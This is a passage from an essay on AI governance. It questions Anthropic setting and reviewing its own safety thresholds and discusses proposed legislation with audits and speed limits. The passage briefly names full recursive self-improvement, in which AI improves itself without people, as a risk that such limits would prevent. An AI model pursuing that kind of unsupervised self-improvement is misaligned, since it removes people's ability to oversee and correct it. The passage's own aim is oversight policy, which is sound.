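In Germany, however, parliament wrote the flexible standard, state authorities applied it and courts could overrule them. Anthropic writes, applies and reviews its own policy, with advice. An outsider who sees a threshold reworded shortly before a model reaches it can't easily tell a correction from an excuse, even if the people who made the change were sincere. A fixed delay would help. If a looser threshold applied only to models whose training began after it was published, a company could still learn from experience but could not use the change to release a model it had already built.

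Anthropic accepts part of this. Its policy states that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators based inside the companies. The legislation would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people. Amodei still thinks that stopping development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic gave a collective action problem as its reason for dropping the promise to pause. A legal speed limit would address that problem, at least among companies under the same law. Lawmakers would first have to define the speed, which Anthropic has found difficult even with all its own data.
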